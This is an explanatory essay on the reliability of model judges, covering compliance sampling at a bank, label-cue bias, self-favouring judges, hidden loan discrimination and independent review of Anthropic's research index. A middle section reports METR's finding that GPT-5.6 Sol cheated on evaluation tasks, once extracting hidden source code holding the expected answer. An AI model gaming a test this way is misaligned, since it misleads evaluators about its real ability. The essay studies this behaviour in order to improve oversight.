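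The officer would need to read about 2,400 passed messages, which would take 81 hours, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten missed breaches. The bank can instead combine its monthly checks. If ten breaches slip through every month, a year of checks has only about a 2% chance of finding none. This works only if the judge, rubric and prompt stay the same, since a year of checks spread over four different judges is weak evidence about the current one.

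She is more likely to find a breach in the same ten hours if she reads mostly close calls, which are passed messages where repeated runs disagreed or the judge's score was near the threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 close calls, and they include eight of the ten missed breaches. If she reads 200 of them and 100 of the other 8,415 messages, her chance of finding at least one breach rises from 28% to 84%. In her estimate of the total, each breach found among the close calls then counts as five, and each one found elsewhere counts as about 84. She should still read some of the other messages, because the judge may pass some breaches on every run with scores far from the threshold, and those will not be among the close calls.

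A stricter threshold would also catch some of the missed breaches, and *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) offers a good design for testing how reviewers cope with the extra false flags. The study divided 78 professional annotators into three groups of 26: one without AI, one with an AI tuned to make few false suggestions, and one with an AI tuned to miss little. The two groups with AI then worked without it, so the researchers could look for lasting effects on how people worked. The annotators received their normal hourly pay and had no financial reason to rush. A bank that copied the design should also avoid giving reviewers a reason to rush, because an officer with a daily quota will treat false flags differently.

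### What a cue-sensitive verdict costs

A cue that changes the judge's verdict does different damage depending on how people use it.

In benchmarking, the bank can end up choosing the worse chatbot. Suppose one chatbot misleads customers in 1% of messages and another in 1.5%, but the judge ranks the second higher because it favours that chatbot's label. At 10,000 messages a month, customers would receive 50 more misleading messages every month until someone repeated the test. A supplier that learned of the preference could also improve its ranking by changing a label, which is cheaper than improving a chatbot. Brown and colleagues warn that people could manipulate automated evaluations with false claims of earlier screening, to get flawed work approved or good work rejected.

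In compliance monitoring, a challenge to one verdict can cast doubt on the others. Suppose an employee receives a warning for the savings message, his lawyer asks the bank to rerun the check without the "drafted by chatbot" tag, and the message passes. The message is still misleading and the recorded reason is still true, but the bank can no longer claim to treat everyone who omits the penalty alike. It also has to find out how many other verdicts depended on the tag.

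If the bank still has the judge and the full inputs, it can rerun the month's 10,000 messages without tags. If 7.5% of verdicts change, as in the earlier example, an officer would have to read 750 messages, which would take 25 hours. Checking a year of records this way would take 300 hours. If the supplier has withdrawn the judge, people would have to read all 120,000 of the year's messages, which would take 4,000 hours. Removing the tag from the prompt at the start would have taken almost no work.

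Decision support carries the most serious risk because a rationale can hide unequal treatment from the person who is supposed to prevent it. Suppose that on identical loan applications, the judge recommends refusing 30% of applicants whose names suggest one group and 20% of those whose names suggest another. Each recommendation comes with a sensible reason, such as a short employment history, so a loan officer who reads one file at a time will find nothing odd. If she overturns one refusal in ten regardless of the name, the final refusal rates are 27% and 18%. The gap shrinks only from 10 percentage points to 9, even though a person approved every decision.

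To find the gap, the bank has to compare outcomes across files and rerun them with the names swapped. Reading single files more carefully wouldn't reveal it, because the short employment history really is in the file. Appeals won't reveal it reliably either, because an applicant sees only her own refusal, and the stated reason gives her no cause to suspect that her name mattered.

### A time horizon of 11 hours or more than 270

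An evaluation's result can also depend on a decision most readers never see. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

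METR's estimate from the same test runs varied with how cheating was counted. Its standard method counts cheating as failure and gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, at least 24 times the first estimate.

The 11.3-hour figure may be too low as an estimate of ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The 270-hour figure is probably too high, because finding an answer key is a different skill from writing the software. Dropping the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and adds that the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

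In this case the scoring rule changed and the transcripts didn't, so it isn't a label effect. But a reader given only one of the three numbers couldn't have told how much depended on that rule, so METR was right to publish all three. The bank makes a similar choice when it decides how to treat replies its parser can't read, and it should report the breach rate under each reasonable option.

### Who should rate Anthropic's research?

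Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude does. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, which draw on internal documents and messages.

The research group Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Telling the two levels apart takes judgement, and Mint reports that over 90% of the work is at one of them. If the raters mistook a tenth of the AL3 work for AL4, the true figure would be about 19% instead of 26%.

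A constant error of this kind probably can't explain the rise. If the same raters had made the same mistake in February, they would have reported more than 1%, assuming over a tenth of the work was already at AL3. This comparison fails if Anthropic used different models or instructions in the two months.

Claude might also favour itself. All ten judges that Chae and colleagues tested gave higher scores to work labelled as their own. The usual protection is to hide the author's name, but here the rater needs it to determine how much of the work Claude did. Only a comparison with ratings by people can therefore show whether the index is biased.

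Using another company's model would remove one reason for favouritism, but it would still read records Anthropic had chosen. Running Claude several times and taking a vote would add very little, because copies of one judge tend to make the same mistakes, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found.

Outside evaluators need access to the evidence and the freedom to publish what they conclude from it. METR had only part of this freedom when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, and the company could have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, but it also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. That warning makes the work more credible, though the public cannot verify METR's account of the review.

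An outside reviewer can disagree with the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections included the size of a staff survey and how Anthropic framed the questions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked further inside the company. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), it found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. According to a summary by Globaia, METR wouldn't be surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3. The assessment doesn't confirm the 26%, because a company's progress can double without AI leading any particular share of the work.

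Anthropic could redact non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know how much they can't check, but they can't weigh the redacted evidence themselves. METR notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

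Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They could check the index without publishing anything confidential. If they drew 300 work items at random and had people rate them, they could estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share of items that Claude leads. For the check to be useful to outsiders, the evaluators would need the right to publish their result even if it contradicted Anthropic's.

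### Compared with whom?

Human reviewers are also biased and inconsistent, so a model judge's faults count against it only if people would do better. Judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a judge labeled 90 AI responses for rule violations. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, and the people's kappa with each other was within 0.05 of that. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), judges and people gave reasoning texts the same safety score 84.7% of the time, compared with 80.9% for pairs of people.

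Similar agreement scores can hide different mistakes. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) had a judge sort chatbots' replies to users who disagreed with them. On the hardest question, which had four possible answers, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a human expert and 0.54 between two experts. The paper takes this as a sign that the categories are difficult for everyone. But where both experts gave the same answer, the judge matched it only 44.9% of the time, so it had trouble even with cases the experts agreed on. After the researchers merged the four answers into two, the judge matched the experts' shared answer 85.2% of the time.

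A person's bias also spreads less widely than a model's. If one of ten officers is harsher on messages tagged as a chatbot's work, her bias affects about a tenth of those messages, and a second officer may well disagree with her. A model judge with the same bias applies it to every tagged message, and a second run will usually give the same verdict.

On the other hand, the bank can find and fix the judge's bias much more easily. It can run one message 20 times with the tag and 20 times without it in a few minutes. An officer will remember a message they have already seen, so to test officers the bank would have to show the tag on a random half of the messages and compare the two halves. With 585 flagged messages, a difference of less than about six percentage points in confirmation rates could be due to chance. If the officers turn out to be biased, the bank can't remove their bias, but it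 can hide the tag from them too.

The bank should therefore give the same messages to officers working alone, to the judge alone and to officers who see the judge's verdicts, and compare all three sets of results with labels from experts who took no part. Suppose officers working alone catch 70 of 100 breaches and need 333 hours to read everything. If the judge catches 90 and officers then confirm 81 of those, they find 11 more breaches in a fraction of the time. That would justify using the judge, but it would not justify failing an employee's message because of a tag that the bank could have removed.
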